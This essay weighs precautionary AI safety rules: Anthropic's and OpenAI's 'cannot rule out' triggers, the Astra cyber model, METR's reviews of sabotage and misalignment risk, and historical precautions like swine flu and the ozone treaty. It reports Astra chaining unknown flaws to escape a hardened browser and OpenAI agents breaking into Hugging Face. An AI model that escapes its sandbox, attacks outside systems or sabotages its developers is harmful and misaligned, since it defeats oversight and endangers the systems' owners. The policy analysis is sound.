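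Both assumptions fit ordinary choices about saving and insurance well enough for economists to use, so a single optimal level of risk doesn't deserve much trust. The model is still useful for explaining how two people can agree on the danger and the growth, yet disagree completely about whether to go on. Jones finds that longer lives change the answer more than wealth does. A person who is already comfortable gains little from being richer, but if AI could double their remaining years, they would be risking years of life to gain more of them. Someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. People who also care about their children or humanity's survival would accept much less.

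Jones looked at spending on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's national output per head. Protection that removed only a twentieth of that risk would be worth $5,000 a person, without counting future generations. The calculation supports large budgets only if money can remove a twentieth of the risk, and people know less about how much risk spending can remove than about any other number in the calculation.

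The 2024 model leaves out rivals who carry on when one country stops, so it doesn't address Cowen's objection that nobody has the option of standing still. It also treats the yearly danger as fixed. If a defence cut that danger from 1% to 0.5%, the limit in the formula would rise from 10 to 20. People whose well-being has a ceiling would use AI for 11 years instead of four and a half and end up three times as rich instead of 57% richer, with a total risk of about 5%. Most of the defence's benefit to them would be the extra growth from using AI for longer.

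## Safety rules triggered by a danger that cannot be ruled out

An AI developer has to decide which safeguards to use for a new model while people still disagree about how dangerous it is. A rule can settle this in advance by assigning the burden of proof. The model can have ordinary safeguards until someone shows that it is dangerous, or stronger ones until the developer shows that it doesn't need them. The choice between these rules matters only when test results are unclear, because clear results lead to the same safeguards under both.

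AI companies usually write such rules as if-then commitments, which are promises to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of danger. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. People can agree on these commitments even if they disagree about whether models will become that dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help an amateur make a biological weapon can promise safeguards for that case and expect never to have to apply them. But the company also has to specify what evidence counts as reaching the level.

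### What each trigger gets wrong

Suppose developers test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and get these results:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 5 | 1 |
| Unclear | 4 | 19 |
| Clearly harmless | 1 | 70 |

A "capability shown" trigger applies the safeguards only to models in the top row. It misses five of the ten dangerous models and raises one false alarm. A "cannot rule out" trigger also covers the middle row, so it misses only one dangerous model but raises 20 false alarms. Four of the 23 models with unclear results are dangerous, or about 17%. The "cannot rule out" trigger is therefore better for any safeguard whose break-even probability is below 17%, which might include extra monitoring but probably not a year's halt to training.

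Both triggers work worse as tests become less informative. If three of the clearly dangerous models and 40 of the clearly harmless ones moved into the middle row, the "capability shown" trigger would miss eight dangerous models out of ten, and the "cannot rule out" trigger would raise 60 false alarms. Something like this is happening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure how much further their ability goes.

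Anthropic changed its own trigger in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Until then, it had specified its tests in advance and aimed for a sixfold buffer between its models and the danger threshold. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests might overlook new dangers or be too cautious, and that nobody yet knew how large the buffer should be.

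### Claude Opus 4

That duty had its first large effect in May 2025. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was far enough from every threshold. Otherwise, the company had to apply a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and confirm through a further assessment that the model did not need even stronger ones. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making weapons such as biological or chemical ones.

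Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. But the model contained enough knowledge of the subject that the company could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

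The screening imposed a moderate burden. In tests that Anthropic had published a few months earlier, a version of the classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A developer can tolerate many false alarms at that level of burden. It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm, because the screening also removes most of the evidence of what attackers could have done without it.

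A safeguard can fail even after it is switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers and raised the company's earlier rating of the weapons risk. The standard had also become easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company argued that these models did not warrant such protection, since few employees could steal the weights and an amateur was more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the public version's safeguards.

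### Astra

OpenAI's use of the same trigger is more informative, because later tests showed whether the suspected danger was real. The company had some warning that its models were becoming dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI expected its next models to reach "high", the level below "critical". Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as high.

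OpenAI gave much less notice of the critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

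OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. By 1 September it had proof of the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. In a test built around 20 known flaws, Astra also found and used two that nobody had reported. The "cannot rule out" trigger brought the safeguards in 25 days earlier than a "capability shown" trigger would have.

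OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the extra computing and delays that resulted from the trigger. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August, and the largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the trigger did not cause that delay.

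OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, despite its critical rating. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to stop the rest, and it alone decided that this was safe enough. It warned that these layers would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

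The framework did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never rated another model critical, so the agents responsible ran on models below the critical threshold. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the agents, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal run that used tools. A threshold based only on a model's ability does not cover the danger of giving a less capable model too much access.

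### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Hacking tests at least produce attacks that experts can examine. Anthropic has a harder threshold to judge, for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can reach this threshold in either of two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

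- The company observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, compute triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year.

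The company rewrote this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose people and hardware once produced 2 units of progress a year and now produce 1, while AI adds another 1. Progress is twice what it would be without AI, but the total has not changed, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic excludes such cases because the total might stay flat, and it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But under this version, a laboratory could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold.

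Under the definition, AI's contribution only has to be plausible, but the company has to determine that the doubling itself is happening or on the way. In August, Anthropic thought its private estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but added, in a sentence that Brinsa quotes, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." That possibility would have been enough to meet a "cannot rule out" trigger. OpenAI acted on a similar degree of doubt about Astra that month, while Anthropic did not say that it had reached its threshold until November.

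Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the change through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares. The original, on 26 October, warned that the company might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. The next version added that this had already happened in the past. These are the main statements from November:

| Date | Source | Position |
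|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 5 November | METR | July's models had plausibly crossed it, although catastrophic risk from them was low |
| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold appears to have been crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
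| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

These positions conflict less than they seem to. METR was assessing the models as they stood on 15 July, and Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The safety document covers one model, while the second amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. On the separate test of replacing all the researchers, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate their work.

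Cotra relied on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That is a reasonable case, but METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period just before it, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. Progress could have doubled by METR's measure and still be less than twice that rate. Four days later Anthropic reached much the same conclusion based on its own forecast. Outsiders can't check that forecast because Anthropic did not specify in its filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

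A trigger based on expectations is still sensible here, because benchmark scores show how fast research was moving months earlier, and a company that waits for them will act late. A statement in a prospectus is also more credible than one in a blog post, because someone who misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued.

### What happens once the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and test systematically whether its models behave as intended. In April, Anthropic reported that it had already launched the security projects. Starting them early was sensible because the work has a long lead time.

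The policy also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand the best-equipped states and controls that bind even a company's chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these measures on its own. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in limited circumstances. One is that it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to build one. Another is that it has strong evidence that every competitor about to build such a model can make the same argument.

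Although uncertainty about a model may be enough to bring in safeguards, development continues when there is uncertainty about competitors. Because competitors keep their progress secret, the conditions for a delay may never be met, however dangerous the models become. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to.

According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, Anthropic also said in its 2 November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control. If the policy required such oversight and understanding, Anthropic would have a limit that did not depend on measuring how much AI accelerates R&D.

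### METR's reviews of the company's case

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

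Outside review seems to have improved the evidence. METR reviewed the February 2026 report and objected that Anthropic had considered the danger of fully automated research but not the danger of a large speed-up before that point. It also asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. The August report included an estimate of the speed-up based on leading indicators, though METR's request may not have been the reason.

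*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows most clearly why the burden of proof matters. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed. But they called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

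That review would not justify action by a regulator who needed proof of danger, or approval of the models by one who needed proof of safety. Anthropic's policy sets a standard between the two. It requires a strong argument that models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but while the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and based mainly on what the models cannot do. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company largely because of those limits, and gave less credit to its safeguards and training. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

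METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### Whether a company can bind itself

The obvious objection to all these rules is that the company can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The first of them dropped a pledge to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold and the company could not be sure it would be safe. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it means Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, the pressure the pledge most needed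 to withstand.

But some revisions are improvements. The 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not justify those safeguards. If the rule had been fixed, Anthropic would have kept spending money on the wrong danger. The public changelog lets outsiders judge each revision but doesn't prevent bad ones.

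Anthropic also judges its own risks, because its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, can demand an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He reads the business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, which would mean that Anthropic decides when to raise an alarm about the technology it is trying to build.

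The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic based its November announcement on future models, and it says that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. The company could therefore say that it has met the threshold without any existing model triggering the required review. METR is examining the company anyway, under a separate agreement.

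Thresholds also differ between developers. OpenAI has a critical level for hacking. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers weapons, misalignment and automated research but has no row for hacking, which Mowshowitz finds odd. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore follow their own rules and take different precautions. Anthropic promises to try to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, which would narrow the gap without setting a common minimum. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

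Even a fixed rule can fail if people disagree about whether its condition has been met. METR's figure of 1.97 is below the threshold by much less than the error in any such measurement. Anthropic's policy mentions one remedy, which is to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards. A small error in judging any one of them would then matter less.

Another option is to decide beforehand what happens if nobody can agree in time. OpenAI already does this on a small scale. When its monitoring raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and they should pause the activity if they can't. Anthropic could give itself and an outside assessor 30 days to agree that research has not accelerated past the threshold, and start the safeguards if they don't agree. Anthropic would then have a reason to show the assessor its best evidence,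 since withholding evidence would no longer delay the safeguards.

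## Past cases of acting, or waiting, on a suspicion

Governments and scientists had to act on unproved dangers long before AI companies wrote rules for doing so. Six of their decisions turned out very differently:

| Case | Suspicion | How likely it looked | Cost of acting early | Time the defence took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1934–45 | Germany might build one | About 10% for a chain reaction in 1939, by one expert's guess | $6,000 at first, about $2 billion in the end | Six years | Germany never came close, and the United States bombed Japan |
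| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic like that of 1918 | Experts agreed they could not tell | $135 million budgeted | Six months to the first injection | No epidemic, but a harmful side effect |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | Common chemicals were destroying it | Plausible, but predictions kept changing | Billions feared, much less in practice | Decades | The danger was real, and the layer is slowly recovering |
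| Year 2000 repairs | Computers would misread the date | Certain for some programs, unknown for society | Over $300 billion by some estimates | Several years | Few serious failures, even where people did little |
| Iraq, 2003 | Hidden weapons of mass destruction | "High confidence" | $50–60 billion expected, over $800 billion in practice | Months to invade, years of war | No stockpiles |
| GPT-2, 2019 | People would misuse an AI text generator | Unknown | Nine months' delay | Nine months | No strong evidence of misuse |

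### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had produced one. According to AI Impacts, he had patented the idea and foreseen its use in explosives by 1934, and the British government had agreed to keep the patent secret by 1936. Grace points out in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that patents usually make an idea more public, but British law allowed an inventor to hand one over to the armed forces. This took almost no resources, but it also protected little, because Szilard didn't know which element would work and spent years on the wrong ones. He told the British in December 1938 that he no longer saw a need for secrecy, the same month that chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split.

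Szilard later recalled asking Enrico Fermi in early 1939 about a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi called it a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

Szilard feared that Germany was already working on an atomic bomb. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939. The Nuclear Museum describes the letter's main request as support for a large experiment to test whether a chain reaction was possible. The government's first grant was $6,000. The experiment succeeded on 2 December 1942.

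People who worry about AI often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, introduced Grace's 72-page study of whether he did. The evidence that he foresaw the danger is stronger than the evidence that he reduced it. He persuaded several physicists to withhold their results, but a group in Paris published in the spring of 1939, and governments took notice. Germany's bomb project stayed small, largely for reasons unrelated to his efforts. The American project also stayed small until British physicists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so the famous letter to Roosevelt that Szilard wrote with Einstein probably mattered less than people assume. To the extent that it mattered, it helped create an American bomb, although it was meant as a precaution against a German one.

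### Swine flu

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that experts linked to the pandemic of 1918. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), commissioned by the American health secretary, reconstructs what followed. By early March investigators had found one death, 13 other illnesses and up to 500 infections, all in that camp. They looked elsewhere in New Jersey, at other camps and abroad, and found no other case of the virus passing between people.

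Leading experts assumed that a pandemic always follows when a flu virus's surface proteins change as much as this one's had. One prominent specialist had also warned that pandemics come every 11 years, a pattern based on only three dates: 1946, 1957 and 1968. But when officials first met to discuss Fort Dix, they agreed that they could not tell whether a pandemic was starting.

A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the committee never really discussed this in its formal session. By some accounts, its leaders rejected the idea during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, since in 1957 doctors had used only about a quarter of the vaccine before massive outbreaks began.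 On 24 March, President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population.

On cost alone, the vaccination programme was reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar financial loss, the $135 million budget would break even if the chance of such a pandemic was about 7%. The programme eventually cost roughly $225 million, including the cost of more than 4,100 lawsuits, which raises the break-even probability to about 12%.

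Injections began on 1 October, although tests on six British volunteers and on monkeys had suggested that the virus was mild. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse or kill. They knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease was affecting between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by then, and the epidemic did not occur.

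Making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, and only the first had to be made in March. Neustadt and Fineberg list among the programme's main faults a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". The government could have made the vaccine, sent it to the states and prepared the clinics, then required a new decision before anyone was injected. Stockpiling might still have been the wrong choice, since the vaccine could have reached people too late in a real pandemic. The programme did leave a much better system for tracking disease, which is how officials noticed the side effect.

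### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that this chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Predictions of the damage varied widely. By 1984, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), the American National Academy of Sciences thought total ozone might rise by 1%.

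Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that 30 years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes when the treaty was negotiated. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years. British scientists had reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. DuPont, the leading CFC maker, fairly described the evidence when it told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive (Centre for Public Impact, *The Montreal Protocol*).

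Governments signed the treaty anyway in September 1987, and richer countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. About two weeks later an Antarctic expedition reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. By March 1988 an international panel had established that CFCs and related chemicals were to blame, and that ozone had thinned over much of the northern hemisphere too.

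In this case, waiting six months would have done little harm and replaced suspicion with proof, but the negotiators did not know that the proof was so close. Acting early also gave them an agreement they could tighten later. Independent panels reviewed the evidence at intervals, and governments raised the number of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. Once companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than predicted. AT&T, for example, helped develop a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit.

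The hole also appeared with very little warning. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, without visibly affecting ozone before the collapse began. Satellites had been recording the collapse, but their computers were programmed to reject readings so far below what the models predicted.

### Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that certain aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories rested mainly on one informant, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not questioned directly.

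United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and their leader, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Supporters of the war argued that only the threat of invasion had got the inspectors in, and that the troops could not wait in the desert indefinitely. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

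The agencies had reversed the burden of proof. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so they tended to take a lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding them better, and Iraq could hardly prove that it had nothing. AI developers use a similar "cannot rule out" standard to apply extra safeguards to a model. A false alarm there uses some computing and causes delay, whereas the one about Iraq led to a war in which nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died.

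The planners also misjudged the price of the war, which the White House had expected to be $50–60 billion. If the break-even probability had been 6% at $55 billion, it would have been about 87% at $800 billion, without counting deaths. Even if an agency had good reason to be highly confident that the weapons existed, that confidence would not have been enough to justify the war at the higher price.

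### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so at first it released only a small version. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of shutting out academics who could have examined the model.

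In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence that the delay prevented any, because the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay also gave limited protection, since in August two recent graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. It did give OpenAI time to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI could also end the delay whenever it liked, but it could not have undone a release of the full model in February.

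### When nothing happens

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could see the resulting failures by setting a clock forward, and in the late 1990s some shops' tills were already crashing on credit cards that expired in 2000. But it was uncertain whether many small failures would combine into a breakdown of power, banking or transport.

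The night passed quietly. Few failures were as serious as the one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Many people decided that the repairs had been a waste, while others replied that they had worked.

A quiet night after repairs is only weak evidence that the danger wasn't real. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would have caused a disaster, and thinks repairs would prevent it 95% of the time. A quiet night is then 95% likely if the danger was real and certain if it wasn't, so it should lower their estimate only to about 49%. A quiet night in a place that made no repairs is much stronger evidence. If a real danger would leave such a place unharmed only 10% of the time, a quiet night there should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%.

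Italy and South Korea did much less than the United States and had few problems, which suggests that some American spending was unnecessary but doesn't show that all of it was. Countries that started late could use corrected software from foreign suppliers, and many of them relied less on old computers. Some of the American money also bought newer systems that firms would have needed anyway.

The ozone treaty has the same problem, but scientists have a better way to deal with it. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because of unusual winds. Judged by the size of the hole, the treaty would have looked like a success one year and a failure the next. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, instead compares the 2026 hole with an estimate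 of the hole that would have formed if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, on top of an average of 9.6 million. Scientists can make this comparison because they understand how chlorine destroys ozone, whereas nobody has an equally good model of what unrepaired computers would have done to an economy.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

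People who oppose precaution often say that it leads to needless regulation. To test this, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A few writers critical of regulation supplied most of the list. The study appeared in 2013 in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. It counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted on the suspicion and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The cases divide as follows:

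| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only one of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Swine flu is one of the four cases. In the second, American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin after it caused cancer in rats, by a mechanism that later turned out not to apply to people. In the third, they were slow to allow irradiated food. In the fourth, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, which returned much more weakly than expected.

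Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, which is less than 5%, but this is not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary. Excluding the bottom categories but keeping the false alarms leaves 64 cases. The false-alarm rate among these is 6% if every unsettled risk proves real and 56% if every one proves harmless. Even this range assumes that regulators acted in every unsettled case, which they did not.

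The definition also favours precaution. Proving that something is harmless is very hard, so many false alarms may stay in the unsettled group for decades. A rule that costs far more than the harm it prevents does not count as a mistake if the harm exists at all. The definition also leaves out alarms that people acted on without their government, such as the supposed link to autism that led some British parents to refuse the measles vaccine.

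However, the list came from critics of regulation, who had every reason to pick their best examples, and a third of these turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain and ozone loss. This is good evidence against the critics' lists, but it doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's further claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, because they did not count missed warnings.

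The publisher, the European Environment Agency, also had a position. Its *More or less precaution?*, in the same volume, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to "vested interests". In its earlier volume (2001), the agency acknowledged that most of its case authors had taken part in the events they described. One of them, Joe Farman, had discovered the ozone hole.

### Fame and hindsight

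The six cases in the first table are no more representative than the 88, so they can show that a kind of mistake is possible but not how often people make it. They are famous because something dramatic happened, or because millions of people expected it to. Warnings that a committee looked into for $50,000 and dropped may be the most common kind, but hardly anyone remembers them. AI Impacts has begun a list of past efforts that resemble preparing for AI, including Szilard's patent, but so far it has mostly assessed how close the resemblance is, not whether the efforts succeeded.

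Knowing the outcome also changes how likely people think it was. After the swine flu programme failed, some officials at the disease centre complained that the press had harped on 1918, but Neustadt and Fineberg found that the centre had brought up 1918 in its own briefing. If the epidemic had come, the same officials might have remembered warning the public in time. Records made before the outcome are more reliable than memories. The swine flu records show officials agreeing that they could not know, and the Iraq records show both the stated confidence and the dissents.

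### What the better decisions had in common

Judged by what people knew at the time, the ozone treaty, the first uranium grant and the GPT-2 delay look like good decisions, and the invasion of Iraq looks like a bad one. The swine flu programme combined a sensible purchase with a hasty commitment. Four features explain much of the difference.

The better decisions usually began with a small step that would also produce information. Roosevelt's advisers put $6,000 towards testing whether a chain reaction was possible, rather than ignoring Einstein's letter or demanding a bomb at once. In Iraq, a few more months of inspections would have been a similar step.

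People also need to decide when they will stop or change course, preferably before they commit. The ozone negotiators scheduled reviews that could loosen or tighten the rules. Sencer, who directed the disease centre, said his agency reconsidered the flu programme three times, but it had not decided before the injections began what evidence would end them.

Outside checks help most when the people being checked cannot ignore them. In 1985 the British government, which opposed controls on CFCs, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole. Benedick reports that American chemical manufacturers paid instead, because they wanted the question settled either way. Manufacturers who opposed controls would find it hard to dismiss evidence they had paid for. Iraq also had outside inspectors, but the governments planning the invasion kept to their schedule despite the findings.

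Finally, a measure that does no harm if the suspicion is false needs much less evidence. Storing a vaccine harms nobody, but injecting 40 million people with it will harm some of them, even if it protects the rest. The measure does not always have to be cheap. The ozone treaty could have imposed large costs on whole industries, and the technology of the day could not meet its first targets. It was still a good decision because the damage might have been irreversible, while governments could have relaxed the limits if the theory had proved wrong.

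The atomic bomb project shows what happens when a precaution costs little to start but has no stopping point. By late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because the original reason for it was gone, but almost everyone else stayed.

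## Which defensive measures each level of suspicion supports

How strong a suspicion must be to justify a defensive measure depends largely on five things: the measure's cost, its lead time, its value if no step-change comes, how easy it is to undo, and how useful it is to attackers. A defence that attackers can also use prevents less harm than it appears to, and may even cause harm.

These ratings are rough judgments:

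| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Value without a step-change | Ease of undoing | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing old software | High, but shared by many owners | Years | High | No reason to undo it | Some, because the same tools find flaws to exploit |
| Detecting new pathogens | Moderate | Years | High | Easy | Little |
| Medical stockpiles | Moderate | Months to years | Some | Easy | Almost none |
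| Offline backups | Low | Months | High | Easy | Little, though a thief can take a copy |
| Emergency plans | Low | Months | Some | Easy | Little, though a plan can reveal weak points |
| Outside assessors | Low | Months | Some | Easy | Little, though more people learn secrets |
| Incident reporting | Low | Months | Some | Easy | Some, if reports describe attacks in detail |
| Ways to verify agreements | Moderate | Years | Little | Fairly easy | Some, because inspectors can spy |
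| Slowing development | High | Weeks for one company, far longer for all | Little | Easy to end, but the lost time is gone | Little, though rivals may gain |
| Capability limits | High | Months or years | Little | Fairly easy | Little, though rivals may gain |
| Prohibiting superintelligence | Very high | Years | Negative | Hard | Some, because governments can misuse the enforcement powers |

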